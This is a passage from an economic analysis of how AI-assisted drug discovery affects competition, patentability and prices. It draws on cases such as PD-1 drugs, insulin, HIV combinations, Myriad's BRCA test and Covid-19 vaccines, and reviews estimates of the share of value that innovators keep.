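*Price changes and within-class competition of cancer drugs* similarly found that, for cancer drugs in general in the United States, price changes were no more closely linked within a drug class than between classes. Prices fell further in countries where health services negotiate them. In *Price Evolution of Selected Cancer Immunotherapies*, Jochymek, Caban and Huk found that list prices of three PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs fell by 23% to 35% in Germany and France, with one exception.

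### Why some rivals cut prices and others don't

An insurer gets a large rebate by threatening to send its patients to another drug. That worked for hepatitis C because the drugs were nearly interchangeable and patients took them at home. Each patient also usually needed only one course, so the insurer could offer one company all its patients without making anybody change treatment halfway through. Many weight-loss patients pay for their drugs themselves, so they respond to the price directly.

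PD-1 drugs are different because clinics buy them, infuse them and bill the insurer. Medicare pays the clinic the average sales price plus a percentage, so a cheaper drug can earn the clinic less. *What drug characteristics explain the wide range of manufacturer rebates?* found a median rebate of 27% among 161 drugs but only 19% for cancer drugs. Rebates were higher for drugs that patients take themselves and for those with more competitors.

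Doctors also tend to stay with the drug they know. Each PD-1 drug needs separate trials for lung cancer, skin cancer and so on, and an oncologist has good reason to choose the one with the best evidence for the patient's disease, even if another would cost the insurer less.

In some cancers, drugs of the same class barely compete. A tumour often becomes resistant to one targeted drug, and the doctor then prescribes another from the same class, so both companies sell to the same patient. This effect is weaker for PD-1 drugs, because patients whose tumours grow despite one of them seldom benefit much from another.

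### How soon rivals arrive

The gap between the first and second drug in a class had already shrunk before current AI tools existed. Joseph DiMasi's group at Tufts University studied 40 classes in which the first drug was approved between 1998 and 2011. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the median gap fell from 4.7 years when the first drug was approved in 1998–2004 to 2.3 years when it was approved in 2005–2011. A quarter of new classes faced a competitor within a year, according to Johnson & Johnson.

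Most of these rivals were developing their drugs before they could see whether the first one worked. For first drugs approved in 2005–2011, 90% of the later drugs in the class had entered human trials by the time the first one won approval, and 57% had reached phase III, RAPS reports. DiMasi describes this as a race in which companies compete before any of them knows whether its drug will succeed. DiMasi and Faden disclose that drug companies help fund the Tufts centre, and the industry often cites short gaps between approvals as evidence of competition, but approval dates are public and easy to check.

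AI design should matter more for companies that start late. Suppose a company begins work only when a competitor's phase II results show that a target is worth pursuing. In the 2010 cost model, the competitor needs another four years to reach the market and the late starter needs 13.5, a gap of 9.5 years. If AI cut the design stages from 4.5 years to the 18 months Insilico needed for its lung drug, the gap would shrink to 6.5 years. In the running example, those three extra years of competition are worth about 2,360 to buyers. Shrinking the gap to five years would also require faster trials.

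Chinese companies have a reputation for quickly developing drugs similar to existing ones. China's regulator approved its first foreign PD-1 drugs in 2018, and by the end of 2019 it had approved four from Chinese companies. There is little broader evidence of this speed. Johnson & Johnson reports that China's share of the world's value added in pharmaceuticals rose by 14.4 percentage points between 1995 and 2020, but that figure includes manufacturing and doesn't measure how fast Chinese firms design follow-on drugs.

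A fast follower sometimes licenses its drug to an established company instead of competing with it. In September 2026 the Chinese company Hengrui licensed a weight-loss pill to Novo Nordisk in a deal worth up to $2.6 billion. As in settlements with generic makers, both companies can earn more by not competing. In the running example, a single owner of both drugs would earn 2,025 a year, while two competitors would earn 1,800 combined. Novo still competes with Lilly, so this deal does not restore a monopoly, but similar deals in a smaller market could.

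### Whether fast rivals remove the reward for being first

The main objection to this route is that a company won't pay for a new drug if others can quickly design around it. Patents make this easier because they must describe the invention, which gives rivals and their software a starting point. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery even as it helps find new medicines.

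In the running example, research costs 20,000, and the original company still makes a rent of 3,850 if an equivalent rival arrives after ten years. If the rival arrives after five years, the company loses 1,775, and no firm that foresaw this would develop the drug. But AI also lowers the original company's costs. Halving discovery costs would cut the cost of research by 19%, to 16,200, and the company would make 2,025 despite the early rival.

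The rival's developer also has to pay for its own trials. In the 2010 model, the stages from phase I onwards account for 54% of the full cost of a drug, or about 10,700 of the 20,000. An equivalent rival that arrives after five years earns only 8,100 before copies of the original drug appear, so its developer would stay out even if everything before human trials were free. A better drug would earn more and keep earning for longer.

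However, the rival is more likely to succeed once the original drug has shown that the target works. If that raised the phase II success rate from 34% to 60%, the rival's trials would cost about 7,800 per approval, and entering after five years would be barely profitable. In a market half the size, the rival would earn only 4,050 and would still stay out. Early rivals therefore mainly threaten the drugs with the largest sales, which can best afford to lose some of their profit.

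Novo's experience fits this. It led the market for weight-loss injections, but Lilly now has about 64% of US prescriptions for weight-loss drugs, according to 张's *礼来Q3营收同比增长39%大超预期*. Bloomberg's *How Novo Nordisk Lost Its Grip on Weight-Loss Market* (2026) reports that Novo's share price lost nearly all the gains it had made from these drugs. Novo still earned an adjusted operating profit of about €4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

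The objection is stronger for drugs that aim at an unproven target. The first company to test the target pays for the failures, and no patent stops others from using the knowledge that the target works. The Tufts data show that few companies waited for that knowledge in the past, but designing a molecule took years then. If AI reduces that to months, more companies may find it worthwhile to let someone else run the first phase II trial.

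## Whether drugs found with AI can be patented

The calculations so far assume a company can patent the drug it develops. That is less certain if AI did much of the inventing. A US patent on a molecule must name a human inventor. The molecule must also be new and not obvious to specialists, and the application must explain to them how to make and use it. Other major patent systems have similar rules. A generic maker can challenge a granted patent on any of these points, so a problem the patent office missed may come up in court years later, when the drug is already selling well.

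In a typical case, a company uses an AI model to generate several thousand molecules that might block a protein involved in a disease. A chemist picks one, alters it so that it stays in the body longer, then makes it and tests it on cells.

### The human inventor

Stephen Thaler, who builds AI systems, applied for patents on two inventions and named his system DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patent cases ruled that an inventor must be a human being, because the patent statute refers to inventors as "individuals". The European Patent Office reached a similar result (Kim, 2026, *When AI drives discovery*), but South Africa granted Thaler a patent that lists an AI as the inventor (Sequeira and Tsang, *Emerging Legal Terrain*).

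The US court did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help. To identify an inventor, judges ask who conceived the invention, meaning who had a definite and complete idea of it. Running the tests that confirm someone else's idea is not enough. In February 2024 the USPTO told its examiners to ask whether a person working with AI had contributed significantly to conceiving the invention. Setting a research goal or running a ready-made model would not count, but building an AI tool for a specific problem might, according to Drug Discovery News' *Data Sharing and IP in AI Drug Discovery*.

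The office withdrew those instructions in November 2025. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) puts AI in the same category as laboratory equipment and databases, so a person who uses ideas from a model can still be the inventor. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the law did not change. The office wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. Examiners also presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the chemist in the example would probably get the patent.

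The patent might still fail in a lawsuit. Rai, in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* (2025), notes that the USPTO cannot make binding rules on what makes a patent valid, and that since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of the law. The test in the guidance, if a judge takes it literally, also requires the inventor to have had every feature of the claimed molecule so clearly in mind that making it took only ordinary skill. The chemist knew which protein to block but had no structure in mind until the model proposed one. A judge who regards the model as an instrument could say that the chemist conceived the molecule on recognising its value, but a judge who thinks the chemist only checked the model's answer would find no inventor.

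Kim, a patent lawyer, argues that the chemist's alteration can give the drug the human inventor it needs for a patent, even if the model's part of the molecule makes the drug new and non-obvious. The alteration would not have to be a breakthrough. Kim also recommends patenting doses, combinations and formulations that people chose, although generic makers can defeat these secondary patents more easily. The model's original molecule would stay unprotected, but a rival would have to run its own trials to sell it, because the regulator approved the altered version.

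If the chemist had changed nothing, much would depend on the type of molecule. Sequeira and Tsang explain that, under US case law, conceiving a compound means knowing both its structure and a way to make it. Small molecules are often hard to synthesise, so a chemist who works out how to make one contributes to its conception. Peptides and antibodies are chains of amino acids, and a company can often order one from a supplier by sending the sequence. If a model generated the sequence, a court might find that no person conceived the molecule.

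Insilico's lung drug, rentosertib, could test whether drugs found with AI can be patented. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III* compares the company's account of its research with its two US patents on the drug, which name only people as inventors. One AI system ranked the protein TNIK first among possible targets of its kind, and another used 30 generative models to design compounds against it. Insilico's scientists chose which site on the protein to target, added a chemical requirement to narrow the results, and decided which compounds to make. No court has decided how much of a molecule's conception must happen in a person's mind.

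A company that names the wrong inventors could lose its patent. It can usually correct a mistaken list, but it cannot add a human inventor if there was none. In April 2026 the same appeals court held, in a case about a different product, that a patent is invalid if its list of inventors is wrong and cannot be corrected. Kim adds that if the company knew a model had done the inventing and named its staff anyway, a court might also find that it had deceived the patent office.

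Companies therefore have little reason to mention AI in their patents. Rai's team found 135 patents held by AI-focused drug companies on molecules and other research results, and only four mentioned using AI. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) points out that compound patents never had to explain how the inventor found the molecule. But the same companies often advertise AI's role to investors, and a generic maker's lawyers could cite those statements when challenging a patent.

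### Whether AI makes more molecules obvious

A patent is invalid if the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Using AI does not by itself count against an invention, because the US statute says that "the manner in which the invention was made" is no reason to refuse a patent. But if judges assume that the ordinary specialist also has an AI model, many more molecules could count as obvious, because that specialist could find them.

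Under US law, a molecule that was obvious to try is obvious only if a specialist could reasonably have expected success. Rai explains that success here means only that the specialist could make the molecule and that it would have some use, so the low odds of success in human trials don't help the patent owner. In Anthropic's protein test, 27% of Claude's designs worked, and at least one worked for 14 of the 15 targets. A specialist with such a model could reasonably expect to find some protein that binds to a given target.

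A patent covers particular molecules, however, and a challenger has to show that the specialist would have arrived at one of them. Estimates of the number of possible drug-like compounds run from 10³³ to 10⁶⁰, and a model may propose different ones each time. A patent is most at risk where a widely available model keeps suggesting the same molecule, and least at risk where the company used a private model or private data. This requirement may therefore come to favour companies that have data nobody else can see. Judges consider what specialists could do when the company filed, so patents filed before the current tools existed are safer.

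Alterations like the chemist's can be routine. Chemists often attach a fatty acid, for example, to make a peptide last longer in the body. If the model's molecule became public before the company filed, the claimed drug would differ from a known molecule only by that routine change, and the claim might well be obvious. Kim's strategy therefore depends on keeping the original molecule secret until the company files.

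A company may also have to choose between arguing that its drug was not obvious and arguing that a chemist invented it. IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025) suggests that unexpected benefits found by AI could be good evidence against obviousness. But the more the company stresses that the model found something no chemist would have thought of, the harder it becomes to present a chemist as the inventor.

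### AI-generated lists and novelty

A molecule is not new if someone has already disclosed it, and US law requires very little for a disclosure to count. Rai explains that a structure in a long list can block a later patent on the compound, even if nobody has made it or knows a use for it. AI can produce enormous numbers of such lists, and a company could publish them to stop competitors from getting patents. In 2024 the USPTO asked for comments on whether AI-generated text that no person has reviewed should count the same as other publications. Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025), in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, expect AI to cause wrongly refused patents for this reason, as well as more patents that teach too little.

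A list of a billion random compounds would cover almost none of the 10³³ possible ones. Lists of compounds designed to target known disease proteins would do more harm, because drug companies are looking for the same kinds of compounds. If the molecule in the example were on such a list, the company could not patent it, and the altered version might be too obvious to patent. Patients could lose too, since Rai cites interviews by the legal scholar Benjamin Roin showing that companies drop promising compounds they cannot protect with a strong patent.

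By making ideas easier to generate, AI also adds to the pressure on companies to file early. In a preliminary comparison by Janet Freilich and Rai, small-molecule patents from AI-focused companies contained significantly less information about tests in living animals than those from conventional companies. Rai worries that patents will go to whoever files first instead of to those best placed to develop a drug.

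### How much a company can claim

A patent application must enable a specialist to make and use everything it claims. In *Amgen v. Sanofi*, Amgen had claimed every antibody that binds to certain places on PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol, and stops it from working. Amgen had identified the sequences of 26, but there could be millions. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2023 that Amgen had not enabled everything it claimed, because its instructions for finding the other antibodies amounted to "research assignments".

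The chemist in the example could easily claim a single molecule, since the application can give its structure and a way to make it. Goodwin's *AI Drug Discovery Tests the Limits of Patent Law* (2025) warns that a company cannot rely on a black-box model to explain a claim. This matters mostly for claims to a class of molecules, where the specialist would need the model to find the other molecules.

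AI might eventually make broad claims possible again. Rai expects companies to be able to claim more as general principles replace trial and error in a field. A model that reliably predicted which antibodies work could have that effect, but with a success rate of 27%, the specialist would still have to make and test most of the candidates. With a reliable model, assuming that the ordinary specialist has AI would help patent owners defend broad claims but make their inventions more likely to be found obvious.

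For now, companies have to make narrow patent claims, which leaves room for competitors to quickly analyse a published invention and pursue related molecules. Quinn (2026) calls these competitors "super-fast followers" in *AI and Drug Patents*.

### Where the money goes if the patent fails

A drug without a patent still has regulatory exclusivity, which in the United States lasts five years for a new chemical drug and twelve for a biological one. The table applies these periods to the running example, with research costing either 20,000 or 12,400. The lower figure reflects a 38% saving, the largest from the 2010 cost model.

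| | Patent, 14 years | No patent, biological drug, 12 years | No patent, chemical drug, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's profit before research costs | 28,350 | 24,300 | 10,125 |
| Consumer surplus, if the drug exists | 78,975 | 85,050 | 106,312.5 |
| Company's rent, research at 20,000 | 8,350 | 4,300 | −9,875 |
| Company's rent, research at 12,400 | 15,950 | 11,900 | −2,275 |

A biological drug is worth developing without a patent, but a chemical drug is not, even with the cheaper research, unless its market is about 22% larger than in the example. Patients would be far better off if the chemical drug existed and had no patent, but a company that expected to have no patent would not pay for the trials.

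Peptides may be in the worst position. They are among the molecules whose patents are most at risk over inventorship, and those of up to 40 amino acids get only five years of regulatory exclusivity because the FDA regulates them as chemical drugs. Antibodies carry a similar legal risk but get twelve years.

Regulatory exclusivity goes to the company that wins approval for the drug, which is usually the one that paid for the trials. A biotech or AI company that only found the molecule gets nothing comparable. With a patent, it can charge a drugmaker for permission to sell the drug. Without one, it has something to sell only while the molecule stays secret, because any drugmaker can test a published molecule for free. Weaker patents would therefore move part of the gain from discoverers to the companies that run trials. Patients might hardly notice the change if the drug is biological. Sequeira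 and Tsang warn that doubts about exclusivity could affect deals for start-ups that hope to be bought by a large drugmaker.

The company that runs the trials would lose some protection too. Regulatory exclusivity stops others from relying on its data, but not from running their own trials of the same molecule. Patents now indirectly stop companies from duplicating trials. Syed argues that some mechanism has to do this because trials are too expensive to run twice.

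### Two scenarios and the fear of lost investment

The legal adviser Christopher Garrison describes two possible futures in Medicines Law & Policy's *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery* (2025). In one, AI makes research cheaper, faster and less risky while protection stays the same, and drug companies' profits could grow enormously. These companies have argued for decades that rising costs justify stronger protection, so by the same logic, falling costs should lead to weaker protection.

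In Garrison's second scenario, companies cannot patent the new drugs, either because no person invented them or because AI has made them obvious. Companies might then abandon whole areas of research. Garrison expects the industry to press for a change in the law or for other rewards, and does not predict which scenario will happen. The first seems closer to the current situation in the United States, since the patent office is willing to grant these patents and companies can easily involve a chemist. The second could still happen to individual drugs through lawsuits.

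The law firm Goodwin argues that uncertainty about patents could itself weaken the incentive to develop drugs with AI. In December 2025, it expected the first lawsuits to be two or three years away. Law firms sell advice on this problem and so may overstate it, but Roin's interviews suggest that the fear has some basis.

Suppose a chemical drug in the example earns 28,350 if its patent survives and 10,125 if it doesn't. If research costs 20,000, the company breaks even on average when the patent has a 54% chance of surviving. If research costs 12,400, a chance of about 12% is enough. The cheaper research would make up for a great deal of legal risk, at least for a drug with a market this large.

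The half-size drug from the earlier example is much more sensitive to patent uncertainty. With research at 12,400, its patent would need about an 80% chance of surviving. Uncertain patents would therefore hurt drugs with smaller markets most, the same drugs that cheaper research was supposed to add.

Syed replies that the trial data needs protecting, not the molecule, so he would replace drug patents with a revised form of regulatory exclusivity. In support, he cites a review of 22 studies of drug costs, 13 of which did not count any research done before human trials.

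That evidence understates the cost of finding a drug, since human trials and regulatory review make up only 54% of the full cost in the 2010 model. But AI has so far saved money mostly in the other stages. If it halved the cost of the discovery stages, trials and review would make up 66% of the full cost, so Syed's argument gets stronger as discovery gets cheaper.

His reply works only if the exclusivity lasts long enough. In the example, five years would not repay the research on the chemical drug even at the lower cost, while twelve years would repay it at either cost.

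### Discoveries that nobody can patent

Some results of AI research have no owner under any of these rules. US courts do not allow patents on laws of nature or abstract ideas, including mathematics, so anyone can use the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 without paying the systems' developers. A company can patent a specific product or process that applies a theorem, but it has to make money from the theorem itself in other ways, such as selling access to the model that found the proof.

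Some discoveries in drug research cannot be patented because they are laws of nature. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down patents based on the link between the level of a drug's by-products in the blood and the right dose, which it held to be a law of nature. The fact that a certain protein drives a disease is also a law of nature, so Insilico can patent its compounds against TNIK but not the discovery that TNIK matters in lung scarring.

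This matters because the most valuable thing AI can offer may be better targets, which would raise the success rate in phase II. A company that used AI to find one could profit from it only by keeping it secret until it had a molecule to patent, or by reaching the market first.

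## Who gained from earlier advances in drug research

Other technologies made laboratory work on drugs much cheaper before AI did. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies adopted combinatorial chemistry, which produces many compounds at once from a set of building blocks and let a single chemist make hundreds of times as many compounds a year. High-throughput screening, in which robots test whole collections of compounds against a target, cut the cost of each test about tenfold. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 fifteen years later. These savings were far larger than the halving of discovery costs in the earlier examples, and they came under patent rules much like today's.

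### Eroom's law

Companies nevertheless got fewer drugs for their money. The number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years, according to Scannell in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Scannell and three colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while research spending kept rising. Part of the decline reflects stricter standards, since a company needs far more evidence for an approval today than it did in 1960.

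Scannell thinks the most important cause of falling productivity in drug research is the growing stock of good generic drugs. A generic's price often falls to around a tenth of the original, and it works just as well, so a new drug for the same disease has to be much better to earn anything. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% now. Companies have therefore moved to diseases for which earlier research found no good treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's. If he is right, the fall in productivity is partly a side effect of patients' gains from older drugs.

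Researchers working on those diseases also have worse tools for predicting which drugs will work. For many cancers, tests in cells and animals are a poor guide to what happens in patients. Suppose a company takes the top scorer from such a test into trials, and both the scores and the candidates' true quality follow a bell curve. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the best scorer of 100 candidates will on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. If the correlation is 0.3, the best scorer of 10,000 will on average be only 1.16 better, so testing a hundred times as many compounds does not make up for the worse test.

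Other causes probably contributed. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tried compounds on patients in ways that would horrify people now, which may have been very productive. The 2012 paper also cites more cautious regulators and companies' habit of adding staff and money to projects.

Since about 2010, annual drug approvals have roughly doubled, and approvals per dollar have risen modestly. Genetics helped, because researchers can build good laboratory models of diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Such diseases are usually rare, so the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Cheaper research is supposed to add more drugs of this kind, and Wouters and colleagues found that they tend to be expensive.

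The companies did not keep the savings as higher returns either. The industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s and are now less than its research spending. Its return on equity, which is yearly profit divided by the owners' capital, has fallen since about 2000 to roughly the level of other industries. Every large company could buy the same tools, and they spent the savings on more drug candidates. Scannell argues that investors put too much money into new molecules, which patents protect well, and too little into better tests, because competitors can freely use any drug target that the tests reveal. In 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, chosen with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

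Besides lowering prices or raising rents, cheaper research can therefore produce savings that companies use up competing with each other. But nobody knows how many drugs they would have found without the new tools, which may have slowed a decline.

### Insulin

Until 1982, people with diabetes injected insulin extracted from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. The biotech company Genentech put the human insulin gene into bacteria, and in October 1982 Eli Lilly won FDA approval to sell the insulin the bacteria produced. It was the first drug made this way, and manufacturers no longer had to depend on slaughterhouses for insulin.

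US list prices rose for decades afterwards. Lilly's Humalog, a slightly altered human insulin that acts faster, cost $21 a vial in 1996 and about $275 by 2017, roughly eight times as much after inflation. Researchers estimated in 2018 that a vial of this kind of insulin cost about $4 to $6 to make. Lilly's patent on the molecule expired in 2013, but the list price kept rising for another four years. Three companies (Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi) sold nearly all the insulin in the United States, and a new competitor needed specialised factories and regulatory approval.

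Lilly reported that Humalog's list price rose 52% between 2014 and 2018, while its net price fell 8% because insurers and the middlemen who negotiate for them took larger rebates. Patients who had no insurance, or who had to spend thousands of dollars before their insurance started, paid the list price.

In 2023 Lilly cut the price of its unbranded Humalog to $25 a vial and announced a 70% cut in the list prices of its main insulins. Novo and Sanofi followed with cuts of similar size. Congress had capped what Medicare patients pay for insulin at $35 a month from January 2023. It had also changed the Medicaid rules so that, from 2024, a company that had raised a drug's price much faster than inflation could owe a rebate larger than the price itself. Cutting the high list price of an old insulin could therefore save the company money. The cuts came 41 years after the new production method and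 resulted from pressure on the sellers rather than lower costs.

### HIV drugs

In 2000, a year of treatment with a three-drug HIV combination cost more than $10,000. India then granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, so Indian companies could legally copy the drugs. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the combination for $350 a year. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poorer countries, paid less than $45 a year for a newer and better combination.

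US prices rose instead. Biktarvy, a similar combination in one pill, has a list price of nearly $50,000 a year, and Medicare's negotiated price for 2028 is still $31,200. The gap with poorer countries exists because the newest combinations are still under patent in the United States, while many companies compete to supply copies in poorer countries. Research and manufacturing don't explain it, since the research cost the same wherever the patient lives and the pills cost little to make anywhere.

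The low prices cost the original companies little, because few people in those countries could have paid $10,000. Supplying these patients turned deadweight loss into consumer surplus. About 30 million people now take HIV drugs, most of them in poorer countries, while buyers in rich countries provide most of the profits.

### Myriad's gene test

Women who inherit a harmful change in the genes BRCA1 or BRCA2 have a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The US company Myriad Genetics held patents on both genes and for years was almost the only company selling a full test in the United States, charging between $3,000 and $4,000. The cost of sequencing fell more than ten-thousandfold between 2001 and 2013, but Myriad's price did not fall. Buyers did not get the half of the saving that the simple monopoly model predicts, probably because insurers paid for most tests and a lower price would have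 brought in few extra patients.

In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company cannot patent a gene merely by isolating it from the body. Within hours competitors announced their own tests for the BRCA genes, one for $995. In 2015 a start-up, Color Genomics, offered a test of 19 genes, including both BRCA genes, for $249. Cheaper sequencing made that price possible, but buyers benefited only once rivals could enter the market.

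Myriad's revenue nevertheless rose in the year after the ruling. Doctors knew its test, and insurers had contracts with it. It had a private database, built from many years of testing, that helped it tell harmful changes in the genes from harmless ones. Its patents had kept other laboratories from collecting the same data, so part of the monopoly lasted longer than the patents.

### Covid-19 vaccines

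Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. They could start from the sequence alone because the vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The FDA authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Trials took most of that time, even though companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for factories before anyone knew the results, and the disease was so common that the trials produced results quickly.

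The US government paid about $15 a dose for its first order of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine and $19.50 for its first order from Pfizer, which sold the vaccine BioNTech had developed. By 2022 it was paying about $26 and $30. When the companies began selling to US insurers and pharmacies in autumn 2023, their list prices were about $120 to $130. The price rose as demand fell and the market passed from one large buyer to many smaller ones. Outside estimates of the manufacturing cost were $1 to $3 a dose. Moderna made a profit of $12.2 billion in 2021.

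Dosi, Palagi and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding drug search under public funding*, write that the public sector paid for most of the basic research behind the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines and "grossly overpaid" for their development, while companies collected outrageous profits. They cite Hussain Lalani and colleagues, who counted at least $31.9 billion of US public money. But the government spent $29.2 billion of that as a customer, buying doses. The remaining $2.7 billion, mostly for clinical trials, better measures how much of the companies' risk the government took on. Moderna received most of the trial money. Pfizer took no development money from the US programme, though Germany supported its partner BioNTech.

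The sellers' profits were still small compared with what the vaccines were worth. If the doses the US government bought saved 500,000 people, and each lived ten more years, those years would be worth $500 billion at $100,000 each. The $29.2 billion would be about 6% of that. Published estimates of the deaths prevented differ several-fold, so this percentage is only illustrative.

### What share innovators have kept

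William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept about 2% of the value of innovation in the US economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He based the estimate on how profits and prices changed as productivity rose, and found that nearly all of the gain went into lower prices. His figure covers many industries in which rivals can copy a new idea within months, so it is a poor guide to drugs.

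In *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, Philipson and Jena (2005) made the best-known estimate for medicines, that innovators captured 5% of the surplus from HIV drugs in the United States. They estimated the life expectancy of people infected in each year from 1980 to 2000 and compared it with that of people infected in 1979, before any treatment. People infected in 2000 could expect to live about 15 years longer. Philipson and Jena then calculated how much income people would need in return for giving up the added years of life, assumed the same gain for everyone infected after 2000, and discounted everything to 1980 at 3% a year. The total gain was nearly $1.4 trillion.

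The estimate for the companies assumes that sales would stay at their 2000 level forever, which gives $74 billion. Subtracting 15% for production costs, based on the price of generics, leaves a profit of $63 billion. Consumers kept the other $1.33 trillion.

The 5% depends on several of these choices. Philipson and Jena credit the drugs with the whole gain in survival, although other care for people with HIV also improved. If the drugs were worth half as much, the companies' share would be about 9%. But if generic copies ended high-priced sales fourteen years after 2000, profit would be about $27 billion and the share about 2%. US spending on HIV drugs later grew to several times the 2000 level, partly on newer drugs, which would raise the share again. The estimate also leaves out patients abroad.

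Researchers have made similar calculations for other drugs:

| What they studied | Sellers' share | How they measured value |
|---|---|---|
| All US innovation outside farming, 1948–2001 | 2% | productivity gains |
| HIV drugs, US | 5% | longer life, valued in money |
| Better cancer survival, US, 1988–2000 | 5–19%, including hospitals and doctors | longer life, valued in money |
| Statins, US, patients starting 1987–2008 | 24% | longer life, valued in money |
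| Cholesterol-lowering drugs, 1990–2010 | about 25% | health gains, valued in money |
| Drugs for chronic lung disease (COPD), 2001–2010 | 37% | health gains, valued in money |
| Twelve drug approvals, England | 51% | health the same money could buy elsewhere |

Sellers of statins, pills that lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, received about $300 billion in revenue before production costs, or 24% of the drugs' value. The innovator's share in the running example is close to that, at 23%. The share is much lower for HIV drugs because patients value staying alive at many times the drugs' price.

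The share also depends on how much of a drug's life researchers count. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, consumers' yearly share reached 85% after the main products lost their exclusivity, and generic makers also took some of the surplus. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a systematic review, summarises a 2016 study by Branstetter of US generics that reached the market early through patent challenges. In that study, consumers gained $42 billion and producers lost $32.5 billion. People did not use more of the drugs, so most of the gain was a transfer from the companies. In the running example, by contrast, the number of treatments doubles when copies arrive.

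### Health the money could have bought elsewhere

The last estimate in the table is so much higher because it uses a different value for health. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a fixed budget, so money it spends on a new drug is not available for other care. Evidence suggests that patients gain about one extra year in full health for every £15,000 the NHS spends on existing services. NICE's long-standing limit was higher, at £20,000 to £30,000 per extra year in full health, and NICE accepted up to £50,000 for some drugs at the end of life.

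Woods, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers*, give an example in which 1,000 patients a year start a drug that gives each of them half a year in full health. The company charges £30,000 for each year of health gained during its ten-year patent, after which copies cost almost nothing. During the patent, the NHS gives up two years of other patients' health for each year the drug provides. With a discount rate of 3.5% a year, NHS patients as a whole come out ahead only in year 26, and over a century the company gets 60% of the value and patients get 40%. At a price of £15,000, the company would get 30%.

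They then applied the method to twelve decisions by NICE. The companies' share ranged from 6% for rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, to 260% for pembrolizumab in lung cancer. Seven of the twelve, mostly cancer drugs, had shares above 100%, which means that the NHS would have gained more health by spending the money on other care, even counting the years when cheap copies are available. The overall share was 51%, but it would be 37% without the decision on enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug that accounts for just over half of what the companies received.

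If a year in full health is valued at £60,000, the companies' shares fall to between 1% and 65%. Woods and colleagues point out that the drugs that caused patients a net loss of health still do so at any valuation. None of these figures is net of research costs, so they cannot show the companies' rent.

### Whether a low share means companies earn too little

Philipson and Jena conclude from their 5% estimate that drug sellers should keep more of the value their drugs create. If a company keeps 5% of a drug's value, a project that costs $2 billion has to create $40 billion of value to break even, so society loses any such project that would create between $2 billion and $40 billion. They estimate that a complete cure for AIDS in 2010 would have been worth another $1.8 trillion.

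This is a serious argument about drugs that nobody develops, but a weaker case for paying more for drugs in general. A 5% share of a very large value can cover the cost of the research several times over. The FDA had approved 15 HIV drugs by the end of 2000. Even at $2.6 billion each, the highest published average, their research would have cost $39 billion, against a profit of $63 billion. The comparison is rough. The profit figure assumes that sales never fall, which overstates the rent, but it is discounted to 1980 while the research cost is not, which understates it. Higher prices would also apply to drugs that were already profitable, and Dubois and colleagues' estimate implies that the extra revenue would bring few new drugs.

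Critics of value-based prices say that a fair price should cover the cost of the research, its risks and a reasonable return, rather than reflect the drug's value to patients. People with type 1 diabetes die without insulin, so its value to them would justify almost any price. For most necessities, such as clean water, competition keeps the price near the cost of supply. Buyers keep nearly all of the value, and few people think the sellers deserve more.

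Three different companies developed the first three protease inhibitors, the drugs that turned HIV from a fatal disease into a chronic one, and the FDA approved all three within four months of one another. If any one company had given up, patients would still have had a similar drug almost at once. Each company therefore contributed much less than the full value of its drug. The public, as well as the companies, contributed to the vaccines.

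Whether patients as a whole gain from new drugs can depend on what the NHS would otherwise have paid for a year of health. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) covers 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The drugs gave patients 3.75 million years in full health and cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion. At £15,000 a year, the same money would have bought 5 million years in other care, so patients as a whole lost 1.25 million. Prices would have had to be a median of 42% lower for the drugs to improve health overall. But the drugs cost on average about £20,000 for each year gained, so they would be a clear success if the NHS would otherwise have paid £30,000.

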